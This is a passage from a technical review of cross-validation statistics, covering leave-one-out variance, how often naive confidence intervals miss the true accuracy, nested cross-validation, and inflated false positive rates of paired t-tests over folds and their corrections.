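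This argument does not apply to accuracy. The proof requires a loss with a bounded second derivative, but an item-level result jumps from 0 to 1 when a prediction crosses the boundary between classes. Logistic regression minimises log-loss, and nearest class mean doesn't minimise errors either, so neither necessarily finds the boundary that gives the highest accuracy. If a small shift of the boundary would raise the accuracy, single training examples can raise or lower it too, and T is not zero. A classifier that approached the best possible boundary might avoid this, but a laboratory with 50 labels has little chance of verifying that it has one. Even where the argument applies, it is a large-sample result.

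### Does leave-one-out have a high variance?

Researchers often say that leave-one-out cross-validation has high variance because its training sets are almost identical. With 50 examples, each training set contains 49, and any two training sets share 48. By the same reasoning, ten-fold cross-validation should have higher variance than five-fold.

O'Connell and Speiser call this common claim misleading. It considers only pairs of examples in different folds. Two examples in the same fold face the same classifier, so their training sets overlap completely, and there are more such pairs when there are fewer folds. The folds' training sets are also smaller in that case, so each member has more influence on the classifier. Their formula for the covariance that comes from shared training examples gives these values for 50 examples, as multiples of T:

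| Design | Pairs in the same fold | Covariance, same fold | Covariance, different folds | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 18% | 0.0250 | 0.0188 | 0.0199 |
| 10-fold | 8% | 0.0222 | 0.0198 | 0.0200 |
| Leave-one-out | 0% | – | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |

The average and the part that depends on C barely change. The first-order variance is therefore the same for any number of folds, as long as T, V and C don't change much between training on 40 examples and 49.

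For the same reason, the factors for five and ten folds in the earlier table shouldn't be compared at the same r. Doubling the number of folds halves the number of test examples in each, which makes each fold's accuracy noisier. The correlation between folds therefore falls, and (K − 1)r stays roughly constant. If r is 0.1 with ten folds, it is likely to be a little over 0.2 with five.

The remaining differences between designs come from the joint effects and usually favour leave-one-out. It has only one possible partition, so its variance includes no noise from assigning examples to folds. If the variance from sampling the data doesn't rise with the size of the training set, leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any K-fold design, up to very small terms. In the simulations with 250 examples, the variance of both the squared error and the Brier score fell as the number of folds increased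 from two to five, to ten and to leave-one-out. Under a further condition on how pairs of examples interact, leave-one-out on 50 examples has lower variance than ten repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, which also take 50 training runs. The naive formula omits the same first-order term for both designs.

The old warning that leave-one-out has high variance is still correct for some unstable learners. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) analyses a classifier that ignores all features and always predicts the most common label in its training set. The labels are coin flips, so its true accuracy is always 50%. If a dataset has 25 labels of each kind, leaving out any example puts its class in the minority, so the classifier gets every held-out example wrong and the leave-one-out estimate is 0%. With 26 labels of one kind and 24 of the other, the estimate is 52%.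 Over repeated draws of 50 labels, the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy is 9.9 percentage points with five folds, 11.2 with ten and 18.2 with leave-one-out, compared with 7.1 for 50 independent results.

In this example, no label changes the expected accuracy by itself, so the first-order variance is zero and all the variance comes from joint effects. O'Connell and Speiser acknowledge that such reversals are possible but consider them untypical of well-behaved learners. In a longer version of their paper, Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) note that leave-one-out is known to fail for statistics that are not smooth. A few-shot classifier with well-separated classes should be far from such a tipping point, but one that performs near chance may not be.

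Measures that compare pairs of examples are another exception. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and ordinary K-fold cross-validation compares only pairs within the same fold. More folds leave fewer such pairs, and leave-one-out leaves none. Having fewer pairs adds noise, so an intermediate number of folds can be best.

### Uneven folds are a separate problem

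Folds can also differ because the partition spreads the data unevenly, which Gorriz distinguishes from dependence. Dependence reduces the amount of independent information in the results. With an uneven partition, a rare subgroup may be almost absent from one training set and well represented in another, so the classifiers are trained on different learning problems.

Suppose four of the 50 examples come from patients with a rare subtype of a disease. In about 11% of random five-fold partitions, one fold contains at least three of the four. The classifier for that fold trains on at most one of these patients and is tested on the rest. Stratifying the folds by class doesn't prevent this if nobody recorded the subtype.

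Gorriz compared upper bounds on the true error, made by adding a safety margin to either the five-fold cross-validation error or the training error, on simulated classes with several subgroups. With one such margin, the bound from 50 examples averaged 39.5% for cross-validation and 38.1% for the training error, and with 5,000 examples both averaged 23.9%. Gorriz attributes the advantage of the training error in small samples partly to uneven folds, but the comparison doesn't show how much harm they did. That margin depends only on the number of examples, so the whole difference between the two bounds comes from the measured errors, and a classifier's error on its own training data is usually too low.

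Uneven composition makes the fold accuracies differ from each other, so it shows up in their spread, but positive dependence moves them together and can't be detected from their spread. Averaging over many partitions of the same examples reduces the effect of uneven composition but doesn't remove the dependence.

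## How often do confidence intervals from cross-validation miss the true accuracy?

Researchers usually compute an interval from a run of cross-validation in one of two ways. Both produce *naive intervals*, because they treat correlated results as independent.

### Two naive intervals

The fold-level interval uses the spread of the K fold accuracies. If a is their mean and s_fold their standard deviation, the 95% interval is

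a ± 1.96 s_fold / √K.

A standard deviation computed from five or ten numbers is uncertain. Some researchers allow for this by replacing the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the t-distribution (2.78 for five folds, 2.26 for ten).

The item-level interval ignores the folds and uses the standard deviation s_item of all n right-or-wrong results:

a ± 1.96 s_item / √n.

For accuracy, this is almost exactly the binomial interval for a finished classifier tested on n fresh examples.

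Suppose a laboratory runs five-fold cross-validation on 50 examples and gets fold accuracies of 60%, 80%, 80%, 90% and 90%. Their mean is 80% and their standard deviation is 12.2 percentage points.

| Range | Half-width | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold-level interval with 1.96 | 10.7 points | 69% to 91% |
| Fold-level interval with 2.78 | 15.2 points | 65% to 95% |
| Item-level interval | 11.2 points | 69% to 91% |
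| One standard deviation over folds | 12.2 points | 68% to 92% |

The last row shows how much accuracy varies between folds of ten items. A paper that reports "80% ± 12%" may mean this spread, which is not a confidence interval and has no stated coverage. It is close to the other rows only because there happen to be five folds. With independent results at 80% accuracy, the standard deviation over folds would be about 13 points for five folds, 18 for ten and 40 for leave-one-out, because smaller folds give noisier accuracies, while the uncertainty of the overall accuracy would hardly change.

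### A simulation with 90 examples

Bates and colleagues measured how often naive intervals miss by simulating 1,000 datasets for which they knew the true accuracy. Each dataset had 90 examples in two classes and 1,000 features, only four of which were related to the class. The best possible classifier would have been wrong 20% of the time. The researchers fitted logistic regression with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, ran ten-fold cross-validation and computed item-level intervals. These intervals were meant to miss the true accuracy 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time.

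The naive variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 (√2.65) times as wide. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval that is too narrow by the same factor would miss the true accuracy about 23% of the time. An average correlation of just under 0.02 between item-level results is enough to produce the factor of 2.65.

The intervals missed in both directions. In a nearly identical setting, 16% lay entirely below the true accuracy and 12% lay entirely above it. Training on slightly too few examples would mainly make the intervals too low, so most of the misses must occur because the intervals are too narrow.

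The fitted classifiers were right only about 59% of the time on this hard problem. With 100 examples and 20 features, the naive intervals missed 14% to 18% of the time. In linear regression with 20 features, the naive intervals had poor coverage until the dataset reached about 400 examples. Bates and colleagues expect naive intervals to do better with more examples per feature and with stronger regularisation. They didn't simulate any classifier as rigid as nearest class mean, so their results don't show how often naive intervals would miss its true accuracy.

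### Coverage on real datasets

Real datasets allow a broader test, but the true score is unknown and has to be estimated. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) held back half of each dataset, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether the resulting interval contained the score on the held-back half. Roth measured AUC rather than accuracy, and tested logistic regression, random forests and decision trees, each on 1,774 to 1,850 two-class datasets. Nominal 95% fold-level intervals contained the held-back score 55% of the time with the multiplier 1.96 and 70% of the time with the t multiplier.

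Roth then compared six kinds of interval on 1,761 datasets, this time repeating the cross-validation three times:

| Nominal 95% interval | Coverage, logistic regression | Coverage, decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Fold-level with 1.96 | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Fold-level with t multiplier | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Nadeau and Bengio's variance correction | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Corrected resampled t | 75.9% | 75.5% |
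| Bootstrap of the whole cross-validation | 66.9% | 22.4% |
| 1.96 s_fold, not divided by √K | 87.4% | 86.5% |

These figures overstate how often the intervals miss the true AUC, because the held-back score is only an estimate of it. That score comes from a sample as large as the one used for cross-validation, so it is about equally noisy. Even a perfect 95% interval for the true AUC would contain such a score only about 83% of the time. With five independent folds and normally distributed errors, the fold-level interval would contain it about 76% of the time with the multiplier 1.96, and 88% with the t multiplier. Roth's 55% and 70% are still about 20 points lower. Dependence between folds probably explains much of that gap, but the difference between the classifiers trained inside cross-validation and the one tested on the held-back half might also explain much of it.

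Noise in the held-back score would keep measured coverage low at any dataset size, because the two halves of a dataset grow together and the noise stays just as large relative to the interval. This affects another of Roth's conclusions, that the fault is not confined to small samples. Roth infers this from coverage of 56% or 57% in every size group, from datasets with fewer than 200 rows to those with 5,000 or more. In the linear regressions of Bates and colleagues, where the true value was known, coverage did improve with more data.

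Roth recommends the interval in the last row of the table, which had the best coverage. It is √K times as wide as the naive one, so its width depends on the number of folds, K, which is an arbitrary choice. In the laboratory's case, with 50 examples, it would run from 56% to 104%. With ten folds instead of five, it would typically be about 1.4 times as wide, although the laboratory would have no less information. The 87% coverage is therefore a result for five folds and may not hold for other numbers of folds.

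The bootstrap did worst with decision trees. Roth attributes this to the trees' instability, but duplicates may be a better explanation. A bootstrap sample contains many examples more than once, so copies of one example can land in both the training folds and the test fold. In a separate experiment, Roth found that duplicated rows raised the scores of decision trees more than those of logistic regression. An interval built from inflated scores would lie too high.

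### Nested cross-validation

Bates and colleagues propose measuring the error of cross-validation directly, by running it on part of the data and checking its answer on the rest. With 50 examples and five folds, a laboratory

1. sets one fold of ten aside;
2. runs four-fold cross-validation on the other 40 examples, which gives an *inner* accuracy;
3. trains a classifier on all 40 and tests it on the ten, which gives an *outer* accuracy;
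4. records the squared difference between the two accuracies, and also the estimated variance of the outer accuracy (the sample variance of its ten item-level results, divided by ten);
5. repeats this for every fold, and then for many new random partitions;
6. subtracts the average variance from the average squared difference.

The subtraction removes the kind of noise that distorts Roth's figures. If A is the true accuracy of the classifier trained on the 40 examples, then on average

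(inner − A)² = (inner − outer)² − (outer − A)².

The ten examples weren't used to train the classifier or compute the inner accuracy, so the noise in the outer accuracy is uncorrelated with the inner error. The laboratory can estimate both terms on the right, and their difference is the mean squared error of cross-validation on 40 examples. The laboratory multiplies this difference by 40/50 to adjust for the full dataset, then uses the square root of the result in place of the naive standard error. Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem doesn't rule out this method, because it concerns the results of a single run of cross-validation.

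Suppose the inner and outer accuracies typically differ by 15 points, so that the average squared difference is 225. At 80% accuracy, the variance of an outer accuracy from ten examples is 160. Subtracting this leaves 65, or 52 after the adjustment, so the standard error is 7.2 points instead of the naive 5.7. If the typical difference were 14 points, the same calculation would give 5.4, less than the naive value. The estimate is this sensitive because it depends on the difference between two larger numbers. Bates and colleagues don't let it fall below the naive standard error or rise above √K times it, so in the 14-point case this laboratory would report the naive interval. They found that a stable answer needed about 200 random partitions, though all of these would reuse the same 50 examples.

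The next table gives the share of nominal 90% intervals that missed the accuracy of the classifier trained on the full dataset. The crop data are real radar and optical measurements of corn and oat fields, and the other rows come from simulations.

| Setting | True accuracy | Naive misses | Nested misses | Width relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 examples, 1,000 features | 59% | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
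| 90 examples, 1,000 correlated features | 74% | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |
| 200 examples, 1,000 features | 74% | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| 100 examples, 20 features, weaker signal | 61% | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| 100 examples, 20 features, stronger signal | 71% | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| Crop data, 50 examples, 174 features | 89% | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |

Nested cross-validation lowered the miss rate in every setting, and brought it below 10% in all but the two settings with 90 examples. Its intervals target the accuracy of one particular model. Bates and colleagues chose this target because they could estimate the error relative to it and knew of no similar method for the training procedure's average accuracy. In these experiments, the intervals covered both targets about equally well.

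A single split did worse on the crop data. With ten of the 50 examples held out, its 90% intervals missed the true accuracy 35% of the time, nearly always because they were too high. A classifier with 89% accuracy gets all ten held-out examples right in about a third of splits, and the interval then starts at 93%.

Nested cross-validation requires about 1,000 times as many training runs as ordinary cross-validation. For the logistic regression with 90 examples, this took about ten seconds on a personal computer, and nearest class mean on frozen features would be at least as quick. But a prompted language model, with 50 examples, five folds and 200 partitions, would have to classify 50,000 items instead of 50. The inner classifiers also train on fewer examples, only three per class when there are five per class and five folds. The method's correction for this is based on the assumption that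 error falls in proportion to 1/n.

The .632 bootstrap, which takes less computation than nested cross-validation, did surprisingly well in one setting. It mixes a classifier's error on its own training data with its error on examples left out of each resample. In the simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, its 90% intervals missed 7% of the time and were 1.27 times as wide as the naive ones, while nested intervals missed 14% of the time and were 1.54 times as wide. But its error estimates were usually more biased. On 50 examples from a dataset of community crime rates, it estimated the average squared error at 0.047, when the true value was 0.029.

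*Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* proposes building intervals for the procedure's average accuracy by rerunning the whole cross-validation on randomly reweighted examples. O'Connell and Speiser show that this method captures the first-order variance, including the effect of retraining that the naive formula omits. But it leaves out the joint effects of several examples and needs thousands of training runs to give a precise answer. Austern and Zhou proposed another estimator for the same target in 2020. When Bates and colleagues tested it in linear regression with 20 features and 200 examples, its intervals were about twice as wide as those from nested cross-validation, which already had correct coverage.

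### When the naive interval is valid

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, proved a central limit theorem for cross-validation. It justifies the interval

a ± 1.96 σ̂ / √n,

whose coverage approaches 95% as the dataset grows, provided that σ̂ is a consistent estimate of the relevant standard deviation. As Bates and colleagues point out, one of the estimates that Bayle and colleagues propose is almost identical to s_item. The interval is then the naive item-level interval, and in fact very slightly narrower.

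The two papers don't contradict each other, because the theorem is about a different target, the average true accuracy of the K classifiers fitted in that particular run. Suppose a procedure averages 80%, but the laboratory's 50 examples happen to be good ones to learn from, and its five classifiers average 84%. An estimate of 84% is four points too high for the procedure but exactly right for these five classifiers. The variation that the classifiers share therefore counts as error only when the target is the procedure's accuracy.

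Few laboratories need to know the average accuracy of the K classifiers trained during cross-validation, since they usually discard them. It would be useful to a laboratory that deployed one of the K at random. According to O'Connell and Speiser, a confidence interval for that average is also valid for the training procedure's average accuracy in large samples only if the effects of retraining, which the interval omits, are negligible or cancel out.

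The theorem also requires the training procedure to be *stable*. Replacing one training example with a fresh one can change the loss on new items. The *loss stability* is the average squared change, after subtracting the average change over all new items. For accuracy, this is roughly the probability that the replacement changes whether a new item is classified correctly. The loss stability must become small compared with σ²/n as the dataset grows. Bayle and colleagues note that many common methods are stable in this sense, including some that overfit their training data.

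With 50 examples, the condition does little to justify the interval. The theorem rests on an approximation, and Bayle and colleagues show that the variance of its error is at most 1.5 n(1 − 1/K) times the loss stability, or 60 times for 50 examples and five folds. At 80% accuracy, σ², the variance that the interval is supposed to describe, is at most 0.16. If replacing one training example changed the result for 0.5% of new items, the bound would be 0.30, which is larger than σ². To keep the bound below a tenth of σ², the replacement could affect no more than about one new item in 4,000. This is an upper bound, so the interval may still work when the condition fails, but the proof no longer supports it. The condition is stricter still for the difference between two similar classifiers, because σ² is then smaller.

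If the number of folds stays fixed as the dataset grows, a weaker condition is enough: classifiers trained on different samples must come to get nearly the same items right. A laboratory with a two-class problem can investigate this without extra labels by training one classifier on each half of its data and having both classify the same unlabelled items. If they often disagree, the large-sample theory is a poor guide to that dataset. The test is somewhat harsh because each half is smaller than the training sets in five-fold cross-validation.

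Bates and colleagues doubt that the stability conditions hold in small or high-dimensional samples. In their simulation of linear regression with 100 examples and 20 features, the cross-validation estimate was closer to the procedure's average error than to the average error of the K fitted models. So in samples of that size, an interval that is too narrow for the procedure's average error is probably also too narrow for the average error of the K fitted models.

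### Worst-case upper bounds

Some intervals avoid large-sample approximations by using *concentration inequalities*, which limit how far an average can stray from its expected value at a given sample size, but these intervals are wider. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, Bayle and colleagues found that the narrowest such interval was 91 times as wide as the widest interval from their central limit theorem. The inequalities also require a known limit on the procedure's instability, which a laboratory rarely has.

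Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, use a worst-case bound to answer an easier question, whether a classifier does better than chance at all. They work with brain images, where samples are small and often come from several sources. Their method adds a safety margin to the cross-validated error and reports an effect only if

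cross-validated error + margin ≤ 50%.

The margin depends on the number of examples and how flexible the classifier is. It is meant to cover the largest plausible gap between the measured and true error, and Gorriz and colleagues compare this caution to the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. The 50% is a limit on the error, not a significance level.

Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound of this kind, gives a 95% margin of 17 points for a finished classifier tested on 50 new examples, so a measured error of 20% becomes an upper bound of 37%. With ten examples, the margin is 39 points and the bound is 59%. A classifier that is right eight times out of ten would therefore fail a test that requires the bound to be below 50%. Margins for classifiers trained on the same data are usually larger, because they also have to allow for overfitting. With hundreds of features and 50 examples,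 a margin that grows with the number of features can exceed 50 points, in which case even a classifier with no measured errors would fail.

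## How often does a paired t-test over folds find a difference that does not exist?

The dependence that makes a confidence interval for one classifier's accuracy too narrow also makes a comparison of two classifiers look more certain than it is. Researchers usually compare two classifiers with a paired t-test on the difference in their accuracy on each fold. The test treats these differences as independent.

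### A test on 100 messages

Suppose a laboratory has 100 labelled messages. It runs ten-fold cross-validation with A and B, using the same folds of ten messages for both.

| Fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's correct answers minus B's | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To run the test, the laboratory

1. averages the ten differences, which gives 0.7 messages per fold, or 7 percentage points;
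2. computes their standard deviation, which is 9.5 points;
3. divides this by √10 to get the naive standard error, 3.0 points;
4. divides the average by the standard error, which gives t = 2.33;
5. looks this up in the t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.045.

The 95% interval is 7 ± 2.26 × 3.0, or 0.2 to 13.8 points, so a paper could report that A is significantly better than B.

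Small changes would make the result non-significant. If A had got one fewer message right in the first fold, p would be 0.08. A between-fold correlation of only r = 0.01 would make the true standard error about 5% larger than the naive one, and correcting for that would raise p to just over 0.05.

The Python library mlxtend provides the test as a ready-made function, *paired_ttest_kfold_cv*, with ten folds by default. The function's documentation recommends against using it in practice because the training sets overlap.

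### Repeating the cross-validation

Suppose the laboratory repeats the ten-fold cross-validation 30 times with new partitions and enters all 300 differences into the test. If their mean and standard deviation stay the same, the standard error shrinks from 3.0 to 0.55 points, t rises to 12.8, and the interval narrows to between 5.9 and 8.1 points, even though the laboratory has added no data to its 100 messages.

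The extra differences from repeating cross-validation contain little new information. *Reliable Accuracy Estimates from k-Fold Cross Validation* reports that accuracies from different repetitions were generally highly correlated across 20 datasets, and that the correlation increased with the number of folds.

The next table shows roughly how often the test would find a difference between two equally accurate classifiers, assuming that the correlation between the folds of one run is 0.1 and that repetition doesn't make the average difference more reliable.

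| Repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 15% | 44% | 68% | 81% | 90% |

The rates for repeated runs are slightly too high, because repetition removes some noise from the average. But one classifier will almost always do slightly better on the laboratory's particular 100 messages, and with enough repetitions, that small advantage is practically certain to test as significant.

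### Dietterich's simulations

Dietterich demonstrated the problem in 1998 with two sets of simulations. In the first, which involved no learning, he split a population of items in half and made classifier A more accurate on one half and classifier B more accurate on the other by the same amount, so that they were equally accurate overall.

For instance, suppose A is wrong on 5% of the first half and 15% of the second, and B the reverse. If 55 of a laboratory's 100 messages happen to come from the first half, A's expected error on them is 9.5% and B's is 10.5%. Random train-test splits of those messages tend to show the same one-point advantage for A. In Dietterich's simulations, a t-test on repeated random splits had a far higher false positive rate than the other tests, and the rate rose with the number of splits. Dietterich concluded that nobody should use that test.

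The t-test on a single run of cross-validation seemed acceptable in this first set, and using more folds didn't raise its false positive rate. But the simulation involved no real training, so it could not include the effect of overlapping training sets.

For the second set, Dietterich used two real algorithms, nearest neighbour and the decision tree program C4.5, on an artificial problem, a letter recognition task and a diabetes dataset. One algorithm was better on each task, so Dietterich weakened it until the average accuracies matched. On the first two tasks, he gave nearest neighbour a bad measure of distance, and on the third he made C4.5 answer wrongly at random at a set rate. The ten-fold t-test was then the only one of four tests to exceed its target false positive rate. Its rate was as much as twice the target, which would be about 10% at the usual 5% threshold.

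Dietterich also investigated why t was sometimes too large. In experiments with artificial data, overlapping training sets made the variance only slightly too small, but the average difference was occasionally far from the truth, as would happen if the folds were correlated. On the letter recognition task, the differences on two folds of the same run were correlated, while those on folds from independent datasets were not.

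The ten-fold t-test also had the highest power of the four tests, and Dietterich was willing to recommend it where missing a real difference would be worse than reporting a false one. Some of that power probably comes from the test's tendency to find differences too readily, which also leads it to find more of the real ones. Dietterich called the conclusions tentative because they came from two algorithms and three datasets.

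### A larger test with noisy labels

In May 2026, Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, reported a much larger set of simulations. They used four datasets: handwritten digits, brain scans, forest types and metabolic pathways. To create two equally good models, they

1. drew a sample of 100 to 2,000 examples;
2. made two copies of it and shuffled the labels of the same percentage of examples in each copy, choosing the shuffles independently;
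3. trained the same algorithm on both copies, with the same folds;
4. tested both models on the original, unshuffled labels;
5. applied the statistical test to the differences.

Neither copy has an advantage on average, so every significant difference is a false positive. Zeng and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of the labels and chose the algorithm's settings in three ways, which gave 420 scenarios. In most scenarios, they repeated the procedure on up to 100 samples that shared no examples.

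With one run of ten-fold cross-validation, the t-test's false positive rate averaged about 19% and was clearly above 5% in about 64% of the scenarios. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes, did about as badly because it also assumes independence. With 30 repetitions, the average rate was 77% and both tests failed in every scenario. The rate kept rising towards 100% as the researchers added repetitions.

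If the differences are normally distributed, a between-fold correlation of about 0.13 is enough to produce a false positive rate of 19% with ten folds. A false positive rate of 77% with 300 differences means the naive standard error is nearly seven times too small.

Some studies skip the averaging within folds and enter every item-level result into the test. Zeng and colleagues examined this on two of the datasets:

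| Dataset and test | One ten-fold run | 30 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolic pathways, t-test on fold-level differences | 24% | 81% |
| Metabolic pathways, t-test on item-level differences | 38% | 84% |
| Forest types, t-test on fold-level differences | 13% | 72% |
| Forest types, DeLong's test on item-level results | 21% | 77% |

Tests on item-level results probably do worse because they also ignore the correlation between items in the same fold. That correlation makes the folds differ, so a fold-level test partly accounts for it. The comparison on forest types is less direct because DeLong's test compares AUCs and the t-test compared accuracies.

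An item-level test can be stricter than a t-test over folds on a particular dataset. If the laboratory's seven-message lead came from a 12-to-5 split, as in the earlier McNemar example, the item-level standard error would be 4.1 points instead of 3.0, and the lead would not be significant. Ten differences give only a rough estimate of the spread, which here would have been too low.

### How similar is this to comparing two algorithms?

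Zeng and colleagues' design guarantees that the two models are equally good on average, whereas Dietterich had to adjust the algorithms until they matched. But unlike in an ordinary comparison, the two models do not learn from the same labels.

If five of the laboratory's 100 messages have wrong labels, the errors are likely to harm both A and B, so some of the harm cancels when the laboratory subtracts one accuracy from the other. In the simulations, each copy has its own wrong labels. If one copy's errors are less harmful, that copy tends to have an advantage in nearly every fold, which raises the correlation between folds. Both simulated models also come from the same algorithm, so they may disagree on fewer test items than models from two different algorithms would. Fewer disagreements leave less independent noise to hide the advantage that the folds share.

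For these reasons, 19% may be too high for two algorithms trained on the same labels. Dietterich's second set of simulations used the same labels for both and had lower rates, although the data and algorithms also differed. The argument isn't conclusive, because the same odd example can affect two algorithms differently, and folds would share that effect too. When Zeng and colleagues repeated their analysis with the comparison simulated another way, the tests that ignore dependence also failed.

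The average also includes extreme cases. In half of the scenarios, at least 60% of the labels are shuffled, far more errors than a laboratory would have in 100 carefully checked messages. Two of the four datasets involve predicting a number rather than a class. On the forest types dataset, a two-class problem scored by accuracy, the rate for a single run was 13%. None of the scenarios used a prompted language model or a classifier on frozen features from a pretrained encoder, so the exact rate for few-shot classifiers is unknown.

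The design better matches a study in which two annotators label the same messages, making independent mistakes, and a laboratory wants to know whose labels produce the better classifier. One trained classifier may really be better than the other even if the annotators are equally careful on average, so a significant result could be correct about these two classifiers but lead the laboratory to a wrong conclusion about the annotators.

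In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025) trained one logistic regression in each fold and made two classifiers from it, one by adding a random set of numbers to its weights and the other by subtracting the same set. By design, neither classifier has an advantage. When they classified the sex of 500 boys and 500 girls from brain scans, going from one repetition to ten raised the share of t-tests that found a significant difference between the two by 49 percentage points on average, while going from two folds to 50 raised it by only seven.

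These shares only approximate false positive rates, because Jafrasteh and colleagues kept the random numbers the same across all folds and repetitions, so one version could really be slightly better on new scans. They also chose how much to change the weights, which affects how often the test finds a difference. But the data and the size of the change were the same for one repetition as for ten, so most of the 49-point rise must come from the shrinking standard error. They saw the same pattern with 10,000 artificial examples, but the number of repetitions mattered less with 100,000.

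### How common is the mistake?

Zeng and colleagues also surveyed biomedical studies published between June 2020 and June 2025. They searched only journals with an impact factor of at least 15, reasoning that a mistake common in journals with strict standards is probably common elsewhere. They used a language model for the first screening, and at least two people read every study that it flagged as containing a relevant test or interval.

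| Selection step | Studies remaining |
|---|---|
| Matched the search for cross-validation and words such as "outperforms" or "benchmark" | 2,400 |
| Compared the predictive performance of models | 1,875 |
| Clearly reported a test or confidence interval for the comparison | 867 |
| Clearly based it on the results of test folds | 265 |
| Reported a test, and not only an interval | 210 |

The last step also removed one study whose test was invalid for an unrelated reason, leaving 210. Of these, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes independent results, most often the paired t-test or a Wilcoxon test. The other six used a test that allows for the dependence. The percentage didn't clearly change over the five years, and it wasn't significantly related to the journal's impact factor or policies, or to whether the researchers shared their data and code. Among fields with at least ten studies, neuroscience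 had the lowest percentage, at 84%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that researchers are unaware of the problem rather than careless, and admit making the same mistake in three of their own earlier papers.

The 97% applies only to studies that clearly ran a test on fold results. The 204 studies are about 11% of the 1,875 that compared models. The others were not necessarily sound, since 1,008 of them reported no clear test or interval and many others described their procedure too vaguely to judge. Some avoided the problem by not using cross-validation for the comparison.

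The survey also provides little evidence about papers that propose few-shot methods, because it covers biomedical journals. Zeng and colleagues observe that researchers who develop machine learning algorithms mostly report accuracies on several datasets without any formal test. Such papers may lack a test more often than they use an invalid one.

### An invalid test does not make a finding false

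Zeng and colleagues caution that their survey does not show that 97% of the studies reached false conclusions. The false positive rate applies only to comparisons with no real difference, and nobody knows how many of the 204 studies made such a comparison. Dependence between folds distorts the standard error, but the measured difference is still a valid estimate, provided no information leaked from the test data into training.

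A large difference can remain significant even with a much larger standard error. If A had led B by 20 points on the 100 messages, with the same spread between folds, the t-test would give t = 6.7. If the naive standard error were 1.6 times too small, which is about what a false positive rate of 19% implies, correcting it would reduce t to 4.2, and p would still be below 0.01. With the actual lead of 7 points, the same correction would reduce t from 2.33 to 1.46 and raise p to about 0.18. A may still be the better classifier, and 7 points is still the laboratory's estimate of its lead, but 100 messages would not be enough to rule out chance.

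## Which tests allow for the dependence between folds, and what do they cost?

A valid test needs a standard error that accounts for the correlation between folds, but one run of cross-validation isn't enough to estimate that correlation. Some tests assume a value for it, which leaves their false positive rate uncertain. Others split the data in a way that lets them estimate it, which leaves less data for training. Others are so conservative that the exact value hardly matters, but they have less power.

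### The corrected resampled t-test

Zeng and colleagues found only six studies that allowed for the dependence between folds, and four of them used Nadeau and Bengio's corrected resampled t-test. This test uses the ordinary cross-validation results and changes only the standard error.

As with the accuracies of K folds, the mean of J fold-level differences has variance s²[1/J + r(J − 1)/J], while their sample variance S² averages only s²(1 − r). Dividing the first expression by (1 − r)s² gives the factor by which the laboratory should multiply S²:

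1/J + r/(1 − r).

The ordinary t-test uses 1/J alone. Nadeau and Bengio set r equal to the share of the data in each test set, which turns r/(1 − r) into n_test/n_train. The test statistic is therefore

t = (mean difference) / √[(1/J + n_test/n_train) S²],

with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

Each fold of the 100 messages has ten test messages and 90 training messages, so the factor is 1/10 + 10/90 = 0.211 instead of 0.1. The standard deviation of the ten differences was 9.5 points, so the standard error rises from 3.0 to 4.4 points. A's lead of 7 points now gives t = 1.61 and p = 0.14, compared with p = 0.045 from the naive test. The 95% interval runs from −3 to 17 points.

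If the laboratory repeats the cross-validation 30 times and the mean and standard deviation stay the same, J is 300 and the factor falls to 0.114. The standard error is then 3.2 points, t is 2.2 and p is 0.03. Further repetitions would change little because the second term doesn't shrink, so t can't exceed 2.21.

The fall in p from 0.14 to 0.03 is odd, because the laboratory still has the same 100 messages. p falls partly because the first term of the factor has almost disappeared, and partly because the test now uses 299 degrees of freedom, as if 300 separate results had gone into the standard deviation. With nine degrees of freedom, the same t would give a p-value of about 0.06.

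The assumed correlation matters even more. The next table shows the result of the 30 repetitions for different average correlations among the 300 differences.

| Average correlation | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 points | 3.1 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 (assumed by the test) | 3.2 points | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.15 | 4.0 points | 1.7 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 4.8 points | 1.5 | 0.14 |

If the true value is above about 0.12, A's lead is not significant, and nothing in the 300 differences shows whether it is.

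### When the assumed correlation is right

Two random test sets that each contain 10% of the data share 10% of their examples on average. If retraining made no difference to the results, this overlap would be the only source of correlation, and r would be 0.1. The assumption therefore suits both repeated random splits, for which Nadeau and Bengio designed it, and cross-validation with many repetitions.

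In a single run of cross-validation, the test folds don't overlap. If retraining didn't affect the results, r would be zero, the corrected variance would be about twice the true one, and the false positive rate with ten folds would be about 1%. The value of 0.1 is therefore only a rough allowance for the effects of retraining. Corani and Benavoli (2015), in *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, cite earlier work in which this value also performed well in single runs. They point out that repeated runs add a second kind of correlation, from overlapping test sets, and that researchers usually ignore it.

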